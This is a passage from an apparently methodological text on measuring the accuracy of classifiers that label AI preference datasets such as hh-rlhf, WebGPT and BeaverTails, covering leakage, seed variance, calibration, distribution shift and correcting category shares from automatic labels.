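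Cross-validation makes better use of the labels a team already has. The team divides the hand-labelled set into five parts, trains five classifiers on four parts each, and tests each on the remaining part. All 203 Justice records then serve as test records, and at the same recall the interval narrows to about 82–92%. But the score is an average for these five classifiers, and the team will probably use a sixth, trained on all the data.

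Wilson's formula doesn't apply to F1, because F1 is not a simple proportion. Researchers can use the bootstrap instead. They draw a new set of the same size from the test results, at random and with replacement, recalculate F1, and repeat this many times. In *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, Yuan and Zobel (2025) did this for nine kinds of classifier on test sets of about 970 to 1,640 items. The standard deviation of F1 was mostly 0.015 or less.

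### Test items that are not really new

Confidence intervals account only for chance in which examples were sampled for the test set, so they can't correct for leakage, where the test set resembles the training data too closely.

A typical conversation with Anthropic's crowdworkers produced about four comparison pairs, and each later pair repeats the earlier turns. Obi and colleagues used a standard function to split their records at random, regardless of which conversation each came from. If every conversation contributed four pairs to hh-rlhf, about 9% of their test records would come from the same conversation as a training record. With a random split, the figure for the hh-rlhf audit would be about 25%, because that team labelled a much larger share of the data it sampled from.

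A relative reveals more about a record's label in *Value Imprint*, where the label mostly follows the topic, than in the audit, where it depends on the assistant's behaviour. The effect is still limited, because if the classifier labelled all of that 9% correctly, its accuracy on the other test records would be 78%, compared with 80% overall.

The 80% score is a fair estimate for unlabelled hh-rlhf records, because they have related records in the training set as often as the test records do. It is too high for conversations from anywhere else. The overestimate is far worse if a team labels both texts of each pair and then splits the texts at random, because about 80% of test texts would have the near-identical other half of their pair in the training set, while none of the unlabelled texts would.

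Near-duplicates from different conversations are harder to find, because a search for identical texts will miss cases such as when two crowdworkers ask how to rob a petrol station in slightly different words. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained an encoder on short messages written by a language model. They removed only the test messages that exactly matched a training message, and the same model had written both sets.

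The remedy is to split by conversation. A program groups all records that begin with the same user message, merges groups whose texts are nearly identical, and assigns each whole group to either training or testing. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, used a reading test that has several questions per passage. They split it by question to keep the training and test sets balanced, so the same passage can appear in both. The overlap matters less for comparing training runs with each other, which was their purpose, than it would for estimating accuracy on new passages.

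Scores also rise when researchers use the test set to make decisions. Obi and colleagues may have used their 1,300 test records to choose the best of up to eight versions of the model. If the eight versions were equally good and their scores varied independently, the best would score about 1.6 points too high by luck. The real effect is probably smaller, because successive versions of one model make mostly the same errors. The effect grows with the number of versions tried. Under the same assumptions, it would be about 2.8 points with a hundred versions. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a third set, the validation set, for every choice and scoring the final classifier once on the test set.

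### Checking the outputs afterwards

The 84% from Obi and colleagues' later check of 500 outputs has an interval of 81–87%. This overlaps the interval for the test score, so the four-point difference could be partly or wholly due to chance.

One advantage of a check like this over a held-out test is that it can cover the datasets where the classifier was used. But its value depends on how the team selects the outputs and shows them to the checkers, and *Value Imprint* describes neither. If the 500 were a random sample of all 410,284 outputs, only about seven had the label Justice. The sample also gives little information about Justice records the classifier missed, which would be among the texts with other labels.

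*Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which annotators see a text with its predicted category and say whether the two match. This is quick but encourages annotators to agree with the prediction. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), a study of image labels, notes that people tend to confirm a proposed category if it sounds reasonable. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators who corrected AI-made labels showed a weak tendency to report too few errors. Those with negative attitudes towards AI were more accurate overall, although they changed more correct labels. Bonus payments for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

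A small bias of this kind could explain the gap in *Value Imprint*. If the classifier's true accuracy was 80% and the checkers accepted one in five of the wrong labels, they would have judged 84% of its labels correct.

Hiding the prediction prevents this but takes about twice as long, judging by the image study. A team could label about 250 outputs blind in the time needed to check 500. The margin of error would grow from about 3 to 4.5 points, but that is usually worth accepting because a larger sample does not reduce bias.

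Seeing the prediction can also help annotators. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels what texts reveal about their speakers, annotators working through large batches rarely assigned a wrong label but often overlooked a correct one. On texts where people and the language model disagreed, the annotators' recall was often only about 50%, and the model found some of the labels they missed. The team therefore revealed the model's answer only after the annotator had made a first judgement. Comparing the first and second judgements would show how much the prediction influenced people.

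### The same training with a different seed

Fine-tuning involves random choices. A number called the seed determines the starting weights of the final layer, the order of the training records and the parts of the network that dropout switches off. Changing only the seed produces a different classifier.

Yuan and Zobel trained several transformers 100 times each, changing only the seed. The table shows their results for classifying sentences from financial news as positive, negative or neutral. XLNet is another transformer from the same period as RoBERTa.

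| Model | F1 in the bootstrap test | Bootstrap SD | Mean F1, 100 seeds | SD across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.96 | 0.006 | 0.83 | 0.111 |
| RoBERTa | 0.78 | 0.013 | 0.76 | 0.179 |
| XLNet | 0.54 | 0.014 | 0.67 | 0.209 |

Over 100 seeds, BERT scores 0.16 higher than XLNet, compared with 0.42 higher in the bootstrap results. The bootstrap results also make both scores look more precise than they are, because the seed affects them more than ten times as much as the choice of test items.

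Variation this large probably comes from runs that fail completely, for example by giving every text the same label. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), one RoBERTa run never correctly identified a positive example. On one dataset, recall averaged 0.42 over ten seeds with a standard deviation of 0.30. Yuan and Zobel did little to tune the training settings, which may have made failures more common. Khan and Misri found much less variation. With 2,818 training examples, four seeds all reached 86.8% or 86.9% accuracy, although two seeds differed by 2.3 points with only 564 examples.

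A team can use the validation set to identify failed runs and discard them. Yuan and Zobel object to choosing seeds by their results, and they are right when the goal is to compare methods, since the method with the most attempts would tend to win. The objection is weaker when a team only wants to label a dataset, because the team will use one particular classifier and can measure its accuracy on an untouched test set, however many runs came before it.

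Runs with equal accuracy can still give different labels. Khan and Misri's four best classifiers disagreed on an average of 9.5% of test items. Zhou and colleagues found that RoBERTa's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions barely changed with the seed, but two runs gave different answers to about 5% of the questions. If *Value Imprint*'s classifier were as unstable as Khan and Misri's, another seed would change the labels of about 32,000 of the 338,704 hh-rlhf texts. Obi and colleagues report only one set of scores, so the actual number is unknown. Training five classifiers and taking the majority label would reduce this instability, and the texts they disagree on would be good ones to check by hand.

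### Does 90% confidence mean 90% correct?

Each automatic label comes with a probability, the classifier's confidence. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the labels with 90% confidence are correct. To test this, researchers sort the test items into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Here is an invented example with 1,000 items:

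| Average confidence | Items | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 88% | 7 points |
| 75% | 250 | 65% | 10 points |
| 50% | 150 | 46% | 4 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by each bin's share of the items: 0.6 × 7 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.15 × 4 = 7.3 points, or 0.073.

Calibration matters when a team keeps only high-confidence labels. If this classifier labelled a large dataset and 200,000 labels fell in the top bin, the stated confidence would imply 10,000 errors, but about 24,000 labels would be wrong. Filtering can also distort the mix of categories. If the classifier is less confident about Empathy, as its low F1 for that value suggests, filtering will remove a larger share of those labels.

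Researchers disagree about how well calibrated fine-tuned encoders are. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Desai and Durrett as evidence that BERT and RoBERTa are well calibrated after fine-tuning, while *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026) lists the same study among those showing that such models are poorly calibrated and often overconfident.

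New measurements of expected calibration error (ECE) vary just as much. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues fine-tuned two encoders to recognise four emotions in social media posts. The encoders were much too confident, with an average ECE of about 0.13 on new texts from the training dataset and 0.20 to 0.23 on other datasets. Khan and Misri's best classifiers had an ECE of 0.07. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), RoBERTa's ECE was between 0.002 and 0.033. These values may be so low because the task was easy, and a classifier that is nearly always right can hardly be overconfident.

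Longer training can also worsen calibration. When Khan and Misri trained on 143 examples for 54 epochs instead of 4, accuracy rose by 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant, but expected calibration error (ECE) tripled from 0.067 to 0.206. This is probably because the training loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident about examples it already labels correctly.

In theory, class weights like those in *Value Imprint* should also harm calibration, since they raise the probabilities of rare categories. Piccolo and colleagues also used class weights, but removing the weights' effect from the probabilities did not improve calibration, so their encoders' overconfidence must have had another cause.

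*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the simplest correction, temperature scaling, which divides the scores z by a constant T before the softmax. T is chosen to give the lowest loss on a validation set. If one of two categories leads by 4 points, the original confidence is 98%. At T = 2.8, the average value for the emotion encoders, it falls to 81%. The label stays the same because the order of the scores does not change. Piccolo and colleagues reduced ECE to about 0.05 on the training datasets and 0.06 on the others, but they needed labelled texts from each dataset.

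A team that only wants a reliable filter can skip the correction and measure accuracy above the threshold directly. In the example, the classifier labels 528 of the 600 test items in the top bin correctly, so about 88% of the labels that pass the filter are correct, with an interval of 85–90%.

An overall ECE can hide poor calibration in rare categories, just as overall accuracy can hide poor recall. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* describes a proposal to test categories of similar frequency separately. A single rare value may have too few items even for that. *Value Imprint* has about 41 Justice test records, which would average fewer than three per bin with the 15 bins used by both Khan and Misri and Piccolo and colleagues. The team could only compare average confidence with accuracy for Justice as a whole, with a margin of error of about ten points.

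## Does the classifier work on datasets it was not trained on?

A test score measures a classifier's accuracy on texts like those in the test set. Obi and colleagues measured 80% on hh-rlhf, then applied the same classifier to WebGPT Comparisons and Alpaca GPT-4 without publishing a separate accuracy for either. Chehbouni and colleagues applied theirs to BeaverTails, a safety dataset from another team. Both groups assumed that their classifiers would stay as accurate on the new data, but in published tests classifiers are often less accurate when the data change.

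### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data it labels. In preference datasets it takes three forms, which often occur together.

The prompts in a new dataset may differ from those in the training data, which statisticians call covariate shift. In hh-rlhf, crowdworkers chat with the assistant about recipes and holidays or try to provoke it. Most WebGPT questions come from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and the answers summarise web pages. An annotator could apply the same codebook to both datasets, but a classifier trained on hh-rlhf has not been trained on texts like those in WebGPT.

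The share of examples in each category may differ between datasets (label shift). Chehbouni and colleagues labelled the 58 harmlessness examples in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, by hand because there were so few. They found 62% acceptable, 26% unhelpful and 12% harmful, whereas acceptable conversations were the rarest category in hh-rlhf. If their classifier kept its accuracy in each category (52% for acceptable conversations and about 80% for the others), its overall accuracy would fall from 77% to about 62% on BIG-Bench, because its weakest category is the largest there.

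Finally, the same text may need a different label in the new dataset (concept shift). A reply that asks for more information counts as unhelpful in the hh-rlhf audit, but a team studying medical advice might call it good practice. More examples from the old dataset would not help, because their labels follow the old definition.

### WebGPT and Alpaca GPT-4

The *Value Imprint* classifier labelled 78.17% of WebGPT's 19,578 texts Wisdom/Knowledge, compared with 34% of hh-rlhf. The higher share for WebGPT is plausible because one of the codebook's examples for this category is a question about how rain forms, which is typical of what people ask on an explanation forum.

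The team judged 84% of 500 outputs correct, and this is the only check that might have included WebGPT. If the 500 were drawn from the three datasets in proportion to their size, about 24 came from WebGPT and 63 from Alpaca GPT-4. The classifier could have mislabelled all 24 WebGPT texts and still scored 80% overall. Even if it labelled 20 of the 24 correctly, the confidence interval for its accuracy on WebGPT would run from 64% to 93%.

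Without hand labels from WebGPT, we can only set limits on its true share of Wisdom/Knowledge. If 80% of the labels were right, the share could be anywhere from 58%, if every error was a false Wisdom/Knowledge label, to 98%, if every error was a missed one. For the share to be as low as 34%, at least 44% of the labels would have to be wrong. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that WebGPT contains more Wisdom/Knowledge than hh-rlhf, but not that the share is 78%.

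The results for the smaller categories are less certain. Obi and colleagues note that Information Seeking came only third in WebGPT, at 5.67%. One of the other values must therefore account for between 6% and 16% of the texts, and it can't be Justice, which has 0.04%. Questions about health or law might explain that share, or it might be due to misclassification. Reading fifty of the texts would probably show which.

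Another problem with Alpaca GPT-4 is that some of its instructions are to edit a sentence or write a short program. The taxonomy doesn't cover code, but the classifier has no "none of these" option, so it assigns one of the seven values anyway.

### BeaverTails

BeaverTails contains more than 300,000 question-and-answer pairs and builds on Anthropic's red-teaming data. Its annotators checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and called it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. By this standard, 45% of the preferred answers were harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues ran their BERT classifier on the harmless preferred answers, and it labelled 19% of them unhelpful. BeaverTails looks far better on this measure than the hh-rlhf sample, where 79% of the harmless preferred responses were unhelpful.

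The classifier's known errors alone could produce the 19%. On hh-rlhf, it mislabelled 48% of acceptable conversations. If two fifths of those errors were "unhelpful" labels, it would label 19% of answers unhelpful in a dataset where every answer was acceptable. But if the classifier recognised only half of the unhelpful answers in BeaverTails and labelled no acceptable answers unhelpful, the true share would be 38%. It would have to miss about three quarters of the unhelpful answers for the true share to reach 79%. BeaverTails probably contains fewer unhelpful answers than hh-rlhf, but the size of the difference is unknown.

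The audit and BeaverTails also use different definitions. An answer that is safe in BeaverTails can be an ordinary, correct answer to an innocent question, which fits none of the audit's three categories. BeaverTails' own labels allow a partial test without more hand-labelling. Its annotators judged all of these answers safe, so if the classifier labels one harmful, either the classifier or the annotators made a mistake, or the two definitions of harm differ.

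### How much value classifiers lose

The organisers of the ValueEval competition measured this kind of loss directly. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) describes 9,324 arguments, nearly all labelled with one or more of 20 values adapted from Schwartz's list. Most come from a collection of short debate arguments, and the rest of the main data comes from a European Union citizens' platform and an Indian website of discussion topics. The team set aside two test sets from other sources, one with 279 arguments from the Nahj al-Balagha, a collection of Islamic religious texts, and one with 80 from *The New York Times*.

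The winning system averages the predictions of 12 encoder models (Schroter, Dementieva and Groh, 2023, *Adam-Smith at SemEval-2023 Task 4*). The table compares its F1 with that of three simpler systems.

| System | Main test set | Nahj al-Balagha | *New York Times* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigns every value to every argument | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| BERT baseline | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Winning ensemble of 12 models | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
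| Single DeBERTa model | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The winning system's score fell by 0.22 on the religious texts and by 0.31 on the newspaper arguments, where it was barely better than the BERT baseline. The single DeBERTa model, which the team evaluated after the competition, was almost as good on the main test set and much better on the newspaper arguments. Some of that advantage may be luck, since there were only 80 newspaper arguments, but the classifier that does best on data like its training set does not always transfer best.

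Part of the loss arises because the values are rarer in the new texts, which leads to more false alarms for each correct label. A system that assigns every value to every argument has a recall of 100%, and its precision equals the average share of arguments to which a value applies. Its F1 scores imply that this share is about 15% in the main test set, 7% in the religious texts and 8% in the newspaper arguments. If the winning system had equal precision and recall on the main test set, and was just as good at recognising values in the new texts, the lower shares alone would reduce its F1 from 0.56 to about 0.43 on the religious texts and 0.46 on the newspaper arguments. The remaining losses, of about 0.09 and 0.21, would come from unfamiliar texts or from differences in how annotators applied the values.

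The size of a loss also depends on what one compares. Naranbat, Mohammadi Ziabari and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models*, trained BERT to recognise moral themes such as care and loyalty in posts from Twitter or Reddit. Their scores are micro F1, which pools the decisions on all categories:

| Trained on | Tested on Twitter | Tested on Reddit |
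|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.768 | 0.624 |
| Reddit | 0.673 | 0.685 |

The Twitter classifier scored 0.14 lower on Reddit posts than on Twitter posts, while the Reddit classifier scored only 0.01 lower on Twitter posts than on Reddit posts. Naranbat and colleagues emphasise this asymmetry, but it reverses when the two classifiers are compared on the same posts. On Reddit posts, the Twitter classifier scored 0.06 below the Reddit classifier, and on Twitter posts, the Reddit classifier scored 0.10 below the Twitter classifier. The first comparison shows how far a published score would overstate a classifier's performance on new data. The second is more useful for deciding whether to hand-label new data, because it shows how much better a classifier trained on that data could do.

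Prompted models often transfer better than fine-tuned ones. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared a prompted GPT-4o-mini with RoBERTa classifiers trained on moral themes in tweets, news and Reddit comments. RoBERTa did better on new texts from those sources. On four other datasets, which included short rules of conduct and scenarios from psychology, the prompted model did significantly better on three of them. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 50 or 300 examples from the original datasets often made it worse on the new ones. The pattern was the same on a dataset of language models' answers to provocative questions, which is close to preference data. Fine-tuned models were best on familiar material, but prompted models were best on the part set aside to test generalisation, with an accuracy of 0.87.

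A lower score can have causes other than the transfer. In another of their tests, the prompted GPT-4o-mini was right 91% of the time on reworded versions of one set of texts and 60% on a new set. It had trained on neither, so the new set must have been harder or its labels less reliable. A prompted model can therefore serve as a control. If its score falls as much as the trained classifier's, the new texts are probably difficult for any method.

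### Safety classifiers

Classifiers that detect harmful conversations also do worse on unfamiliar data. *UniGuard* (2026) includes one specialised model that does well on written safety policies but fails on the actions of AI agents, and another with the opposite strengths. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the smallest drop from public benchmarks to new prompts was 6.5 points, and one model fell from 64.8% to 24.1%. Those prompts were attempts to get past the classifiers, so ordinary new data should cause smaller drops.

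Training a classifier on related data helps it label new datasets, but sometimes it still scores lower than labelling every example unsafe would. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tests a safety classifier on two datasets of conversations with AI companions, neither of which it trained on. Training on other companion conversations raised its F1 from 0.27 to 0.42 on the first dataset and from 0.30 to 0.59 on the second. In the first dataset, 420 of the 1,391 conversations are unsafe, so labelling all of them unsafe would give a precision of 30%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.46, which is higher than the improved classifier's 0.42. The classifier also remained poor at identifying the type of harm in this dataset, where its macro F1 over 14 categories rose only from 0.17 to 0.19.

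### Other cultures and languages

Obi and colleagues warn that the Western focus of their taxonomy may make the classifier less accurate on preference data from elsewhere. Their search found only papers written in English, so their rule excluding papers in other languages removed none. The taxonomy has no category for tradition or conformity, two of Schwartz's ten values. A conversation about respecting one's ancestors would probably be labelled Duty or Civility instead. Even a perfect classifier would repeat this error, because it comes from the taxonomy.

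The effect of culture is hard to isolate in the ValueEval data. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues extended an earlier dataset partly because 95% of its arguments came from the United States. The Nahj al-Balagha arguments come from another culture, but they also differ in subject and style, and their source texts date from around the tenth century. The winning system did even worse on the *New York Times* arguments, although they are American.

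Chen and colleagues took a BERT model trained on American arguments and tested it on arguments from China, India and Africa. A prompted DeepSeek model outperformed it on all three. DeepSeek also outperformed BERT on the American arguments, so these results don't show that BERT has particular trouble with arguments from other cultures. With 100 arguments each from China and India and 50 from Africa, the scores for individual values would be very imprecise.

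PRISM, a preference dataset from 2024, would be a good test of whether the classifier works on data it was not trained on. Its 1,500 participants came from 75 countries and answered questions about their backgrounds, so a team could compare the classifier's accuracy across groups of users. With an average of 20 participants per country, the team could compare large regions but not most countries.

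A classifier may also fail on text in another language. RoBERTa learned from English text and can't be expected to label the mostly French conversations on compar:IA. A team can translate the texts or use an encoder trained on many languages, but either way it should measure accuracy in each language. *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Value in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a small Llama 2 model scored 97.5 in English and 59.0 in Telugu for concepts of moral duty. The gap is probably smaller in newer models, but an average over languages could still hide it. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) presents a benchmark in 14 languages, with 50 items on each of five to seven topics per language. Those 250 to 350 items are enough to measure accuracy in a language to within about five points, but accuracy on a single topic only to within about eleven.

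### A check with 250 texts

A team can find out in about a day whether its classifier works on a new dataset:

1. Draw 250 texts at random from the new dataset, with no more than one from any conversation.
2. Mix in 50 texts from the old hand-labelled set. If the annotators no longer reproduce the old labels, a low score on the new texts may be due to a change in how they apply the codebook.
3. Label all 300 blind, and allow the answer "none of these".
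4. Have a second person label 100 of the new texts, and calculate the agreement.
5. Run the classifier on the 250 new texts and set its labels against the annotators' in a confusion matrix.

At a minute per label, the 400 labels take less than seven hours. If the classifier labels 200 of the 250 texts correctly, its accuracy is 80%, with a confidence interval from 75% to 84%. *Value Imprint*'s score on hh-rlhf also has a margin of error, so a difference of less than about five points between the two datasets could be due to chance.

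The team should also compare the classifier's accuracy with the baseline for the new dataset. If 78% of WebGPT really is Wisdom/Knowledge, always answering Wisdom/Knowledge would be 78% accurate, and a classifier with 80% accuracy would add very little. The confusion matrix shows whether the classifier can recognise other labels, but only roughly, because a random sample of 250 WebGPT texts would include about 195 that it labels Wisdom/Knowledge, 14 that it labels Information Seeking and probably none that it labels Justice. The team could instead read all eight or so WebGPT texts with the Justice label, which would reveal false labels but not the Justice texts that the classifier missed.

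The classifier's confidence scores can't replace this check, because a classifier can become more overconfident on new data, as Piccolo and colleagues' emotion classifiers did.

### If the classifier fails

The remedy depends on what went wrong. If the annotators often disagree with each other or choose "none of these", the codebook doesn't suit the new data. The team should revise the codebook and label again, because no training method can correct categories that don't fit.

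If people agree with each other but not with the classifier, it usually works best to hand-label a few hundred texts from the new dataset and retrain on the old and new labels together. More data from the old source is unlikely to help. When Schroter and colleagues enlarged their training set by 40% with automatically labelled arguments from their main source, F1 did not improve on any of the three test sets. Before retraining, the team should try a prompted model on the 250 texts from the check, since this takes little work. If the team then trains on those texts, it will need a new test sample.

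If a new dataset differs from the training data mainly in how common each category is, adjusting the classifier's threshold may be enough. Chen and colleagues did this for a dataset in which most categories applied to fewer than 5% of texts. They assigned each category only to the 5% of texts that the classifier rated most likely to belong to it. This method requires a rough estimate of how common each category is in the new dataset.

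A more elaborate method is to train the encoder to ignore the differences between datasets. In *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning* (2023), one classifier predicts the moral category from BERT's vectors while another predicts which dataset each text came from. BERT is trained to produce vectors that make the category easy to predict and the dataset hard to predict. A third component reconstructs the original vectors, so that BERT doesn't discard too much information. The method can make categories harder to recognise when their shares differ between datasets. If one dataset contains far more texts about justice, for example, the topic itself is a clue to the dataset, and removing that clue also removes information needed to recognise justice.

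If none of this works, the team can still estimate the share of a common category to within about six percentage points from its 250 hand labels alone, because they are a random sample.

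## Can the share of each category be read off the automatic labels?

An audit usually ends with the share of texts in each class, such as the 1.76% for Justice in *Value Imprint*. Estimating a class's share by counting the classifier's labels across the whole dataset gives a biased result unless the classifier misses as many texts in that class as it wrongly includes. A larger dataset doesn't reduce this bias.

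### Why counting gives the wrong share

Suppose 3% of 100,000 texts concern justice. A classifier finds 88% of them (its recall) and wrongly gives the Justice label to 2% of the other texts (its false-positive rate). It then labels 2,640 of the 3,000 justice texts correctly and adds 1,940 false labels from the other 97,000 texts. In total, 4,580 texts get the Justice label, or 4.6%, about one and a half times the true share.

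If s is the true share, r the recall and a the false-positive rate, the counted share q is

q = r × s + a × (1 − s).

For this classifier, missed texts and false labels cancel out when a category's true share is 14%. The measured share is too high for rarer categories and too low for more common ones. A category with a true share of 40% would have a measured share of 36.4%.

With 338,704 texts, as in hh-rlhf, the usual 95% interval around the counted share would run from 4.5% to 4.7%. This narrow interval excludes the true 3% because it covers only the chance variation in which texts the dataset contains, not the classifier's errors.

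Classifier errors distort comparisons between datasets less than they distort individual shares. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) shows that subtracting one counted share from another cancels the constant part of the error and leaves the true difference multiplied by recall minus the false-positive rate (r − a), here 0.86. If the true shares of justice were 3% and 6%, the counted shares would be 4.6% and 7.2%. The order is right, but justice looks 1.6 times as common in the second dataset instead of twice as common. These results hold only if the classifier has the same recall and false-positive rate on both datasets, which is doubtful when one of them differs from its training data.

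### Working backwards from the count

A team that knows r and a can solve the equation for the true share:

s = (q − a) / (r − a).

In the example, (4.58 − 2) / (88 − 2) gives 3.0%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, where tests likewise miss some cases and flag some healthy people. Medical texts use "sensitivity" for recall and "specificity" for 1 − a.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this correction to GPT-5.4's labels of whether items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 hand-labelled pairs, the model labelled 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 3 of the 94 others as similar. If it labels a share q of pairs as similar, the corrected share is therefore (q − 0.032) / 0.840. The study applied this formula to 65,704 pairs. It computed confidence intervals with a bootstrap that resamples the papers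 and redraws the two error rates, because 164 pairs give only rough estimates of those rates.

With several categories, each counted share is a sum over all the true categories. If M_ij is the probability that a text of category j receives label i, then

q_i = M_i1 × s_1 + M_i2 × s_2 + … + M_iK × s_K.

This gives K equations with K unknown shares. In matrix form, q = M s and therefore s = M⁻¹ q. Here is an invented example with three categories:

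| Classifier's label | True Information | True Empathy | True Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Empathy | 5% | 60% | 30% |
| Well-being | 5% | 20% | 50% |

If the true shares are 80%, 10% and 10%, the classifier's counts come to 76%, 13% and 11%. Solving the equations recovers the true shares exactly if the error rates in the table are exact. But suppose that, by chance, the classifier gave the Empathy label to 7% of the Information texts in the test set instead of 5%, and labelled 88% correctly. With the same counts, this two-point error would lower the corrected share of Empathy from 10% to 6.5%, a drop of about a third.

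### When the correction breaks down

The correction divides by r − a, so it magnifies every error when the classifier is weak. If a classifier recognises 60% of Empathy texts and wrongly labels 40% of Well-being texts as Empathy, r − a is 0.2, and an error of one percentage point in the counted share becomes an error of five points in the corrected share.

The share of a rare category is hard to estimate even with a good classifier, because most of the labels assigning pairs to that category may be false. Three false positives among 94 pairs, as in the GPT-5.4 example, are compatible with an actual false-positive rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%. If the counted share were 5%, the corrected share would be 2.1% at the measured rate, 4.5% at the low end of that range, and negative at the high end. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the corrected share is negative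 whenever the counted share is below the false-positive rate.

Replacing negative estimates with zero introduces an upward bias, because it reduces underestimates but not overestimates. In the simulations in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), the correction overestimated true shares of up to 5% when the false-positive rate was 5% or more, mostly for this reason. The intervals can also be too narrow. With a true share of 1% and a false-positive rate of 1%, some types of nominal 95% interval contained the true share in only 90–91% of simulations.

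When one item in a thousand belongs to a category, a false-positive rate of 0.5% produces five false labels for every true case. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looks for pregnancy and fetal harm in police reports of car crashes, calls the corrected count meaningless in this situation. The study applied the correction only to reports that an earlier stage had flagged, 78% of which were real cases. This makes the correction stable, but the resulting count excludes cases that the earlier stage missed.

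The correction also doesn't help when the classifier finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language-model judge that caught only about a fifth of the problems in an AI agent's conversations and flagged none in one batch. A count of zero from such a judge doesn't rule out many real cases. The eight or so Justice labels in WebGPT are similarly uninformative because nobody has measured the classifier's recall there.

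### Is Justice 3.12% or 1.76% of hh-rlhf?

*Value Imprint* gives two estimates of each class's share of hh-rlhf, one from the 6,501 records the team labelled by hand and one from the automatic labels. If the hand-labelled records were a random sample, the two differ by more than chance would explain.

| Value | Hand-labelled sample (95% interval) | Automatic labels, chosen texts | Difference in points |
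|---|---|---|---|
| Information Seeking | 36.96% (35.8–38.1%) | 31.71% | −5.3 |
| Wisdom/Knowledge | 30.75% (29.6–31.9%) | 33.84% | +3.1 |
| Justice/Human & Animal Rights | 3.12% (2.7–3.6%) | 1.76% | −1.4 |
| The other four values together | 29.17% (28.1–30.3%) | 32.69% | +3.5 |

Justice is nearly twice as common in the hand labels as in the automatic labels. The classifier gave the label to about 2,980 chosen texts, while the hand-labelled share of 3.12% would imply 5,290.

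The class weights from training explain only part of the table. They bias the classifier towards rare values and away from common ones, which fits the drop in Information Seeking and the rise of the four mid-frequency values. But Justice had by far the largest weight, so its share should have gone up.

The results don't fit a classifier that misses justice either. Obi and colleagues report an F1 of 0.883 for Justice on a test set with about 41 such records. That score is possible only if the classifier gave the Justice label to between 32 and 52 of the 1,300 test records, or 2.5% to 4.0%. At its labelling rate for the whole dataset, it would have labelled about 23. A count of 32 or more would occur by chance only about one time in 25, so the test records probably differ from the rest of hh-rlhf.

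There are several possible reasons. The sample may not have been strictly random. If it contained many records from the same conversations, the test score would be too high and the interval around 3.12% too narrow. The sample could also include too much of the harmless portion, but then Duty and Civility should be more common in the hand labels too, and the four middling values together are rarer there than in the automatic labels. Or the team may have prepared the texts differently for training than for the full run, so that the classifier missed justice more often in the full run. The published results don't show which of these happened.

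The Rogan–Gladen correction widens the gap between the automatic and hand-labelled shares. If precision and recall for Justice were both 88.3%, the false-positive rate would be about 0.4% and the corrected share 1.6%, compared with the hand-labelled 3.12%. The formula assumes that the error rates from the test set apply to the whole dataset, which is in doubt here.

Obi and colleagues have published both the hand labels and the automatic ones, so anyone could count the automatic labels given to the hand-labelled records. If the classifier labels about 3% of the held-out records Justice and 1.76% of everything else, the sample is unusual or the two sets of texts were prepared differently. Hand-labelling another 2,000 randomly chosen texts would usually be enough to tell a true share of 3.1% from one of 1.8%.

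### What the classifier adds to a random sample

The hand-labelled share of 3.12% doesn't depend on the classifier, so it needs no correction for the classifier's errors. If the sample really was random, the share in such samples would on average equal the share the annotators would find by labelling everything. The team could then have estimated how common each value is in hh-rlhf from the hand labels alone, before training began.

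The classifier is still useful for finding individual texts and for studying small subgroups. A team that wants to read or remove conversations about justice can use it to find most of them. A subgroup that makes up 1% of hh-rlhf would have only about 65 hand-labelled records, so a share of 31% estimated from those records alone would have a margin of error of 11 points.

A classifier can also make the overall estimate more precise if the team combines its labels with the hand labels properly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave a general method for this. For a class share, let f(x) be 1 if the classifier assigns the category to text x and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 or 0 according to the annotators. With N texts that have only automatic labels and n that have both kinds, the estimate is

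share = (1/N) × Σ f(x) − (1/n) × Σ (f(x) − y).

The first term is the ordinary count. The method subtracts the second term, the classifier's average error on the hand-labelled texts. If the classifier assigns a category to 34% of the whole dataset, and to 33% of a random sample where people assigned it to 31%, the estimate is 34 − (33 − 31) = 32%. Survey statisticians have long used this calculation, which they call the "difference estimator".

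Its variance is

Var(f − y) / n + Var(f) / N.

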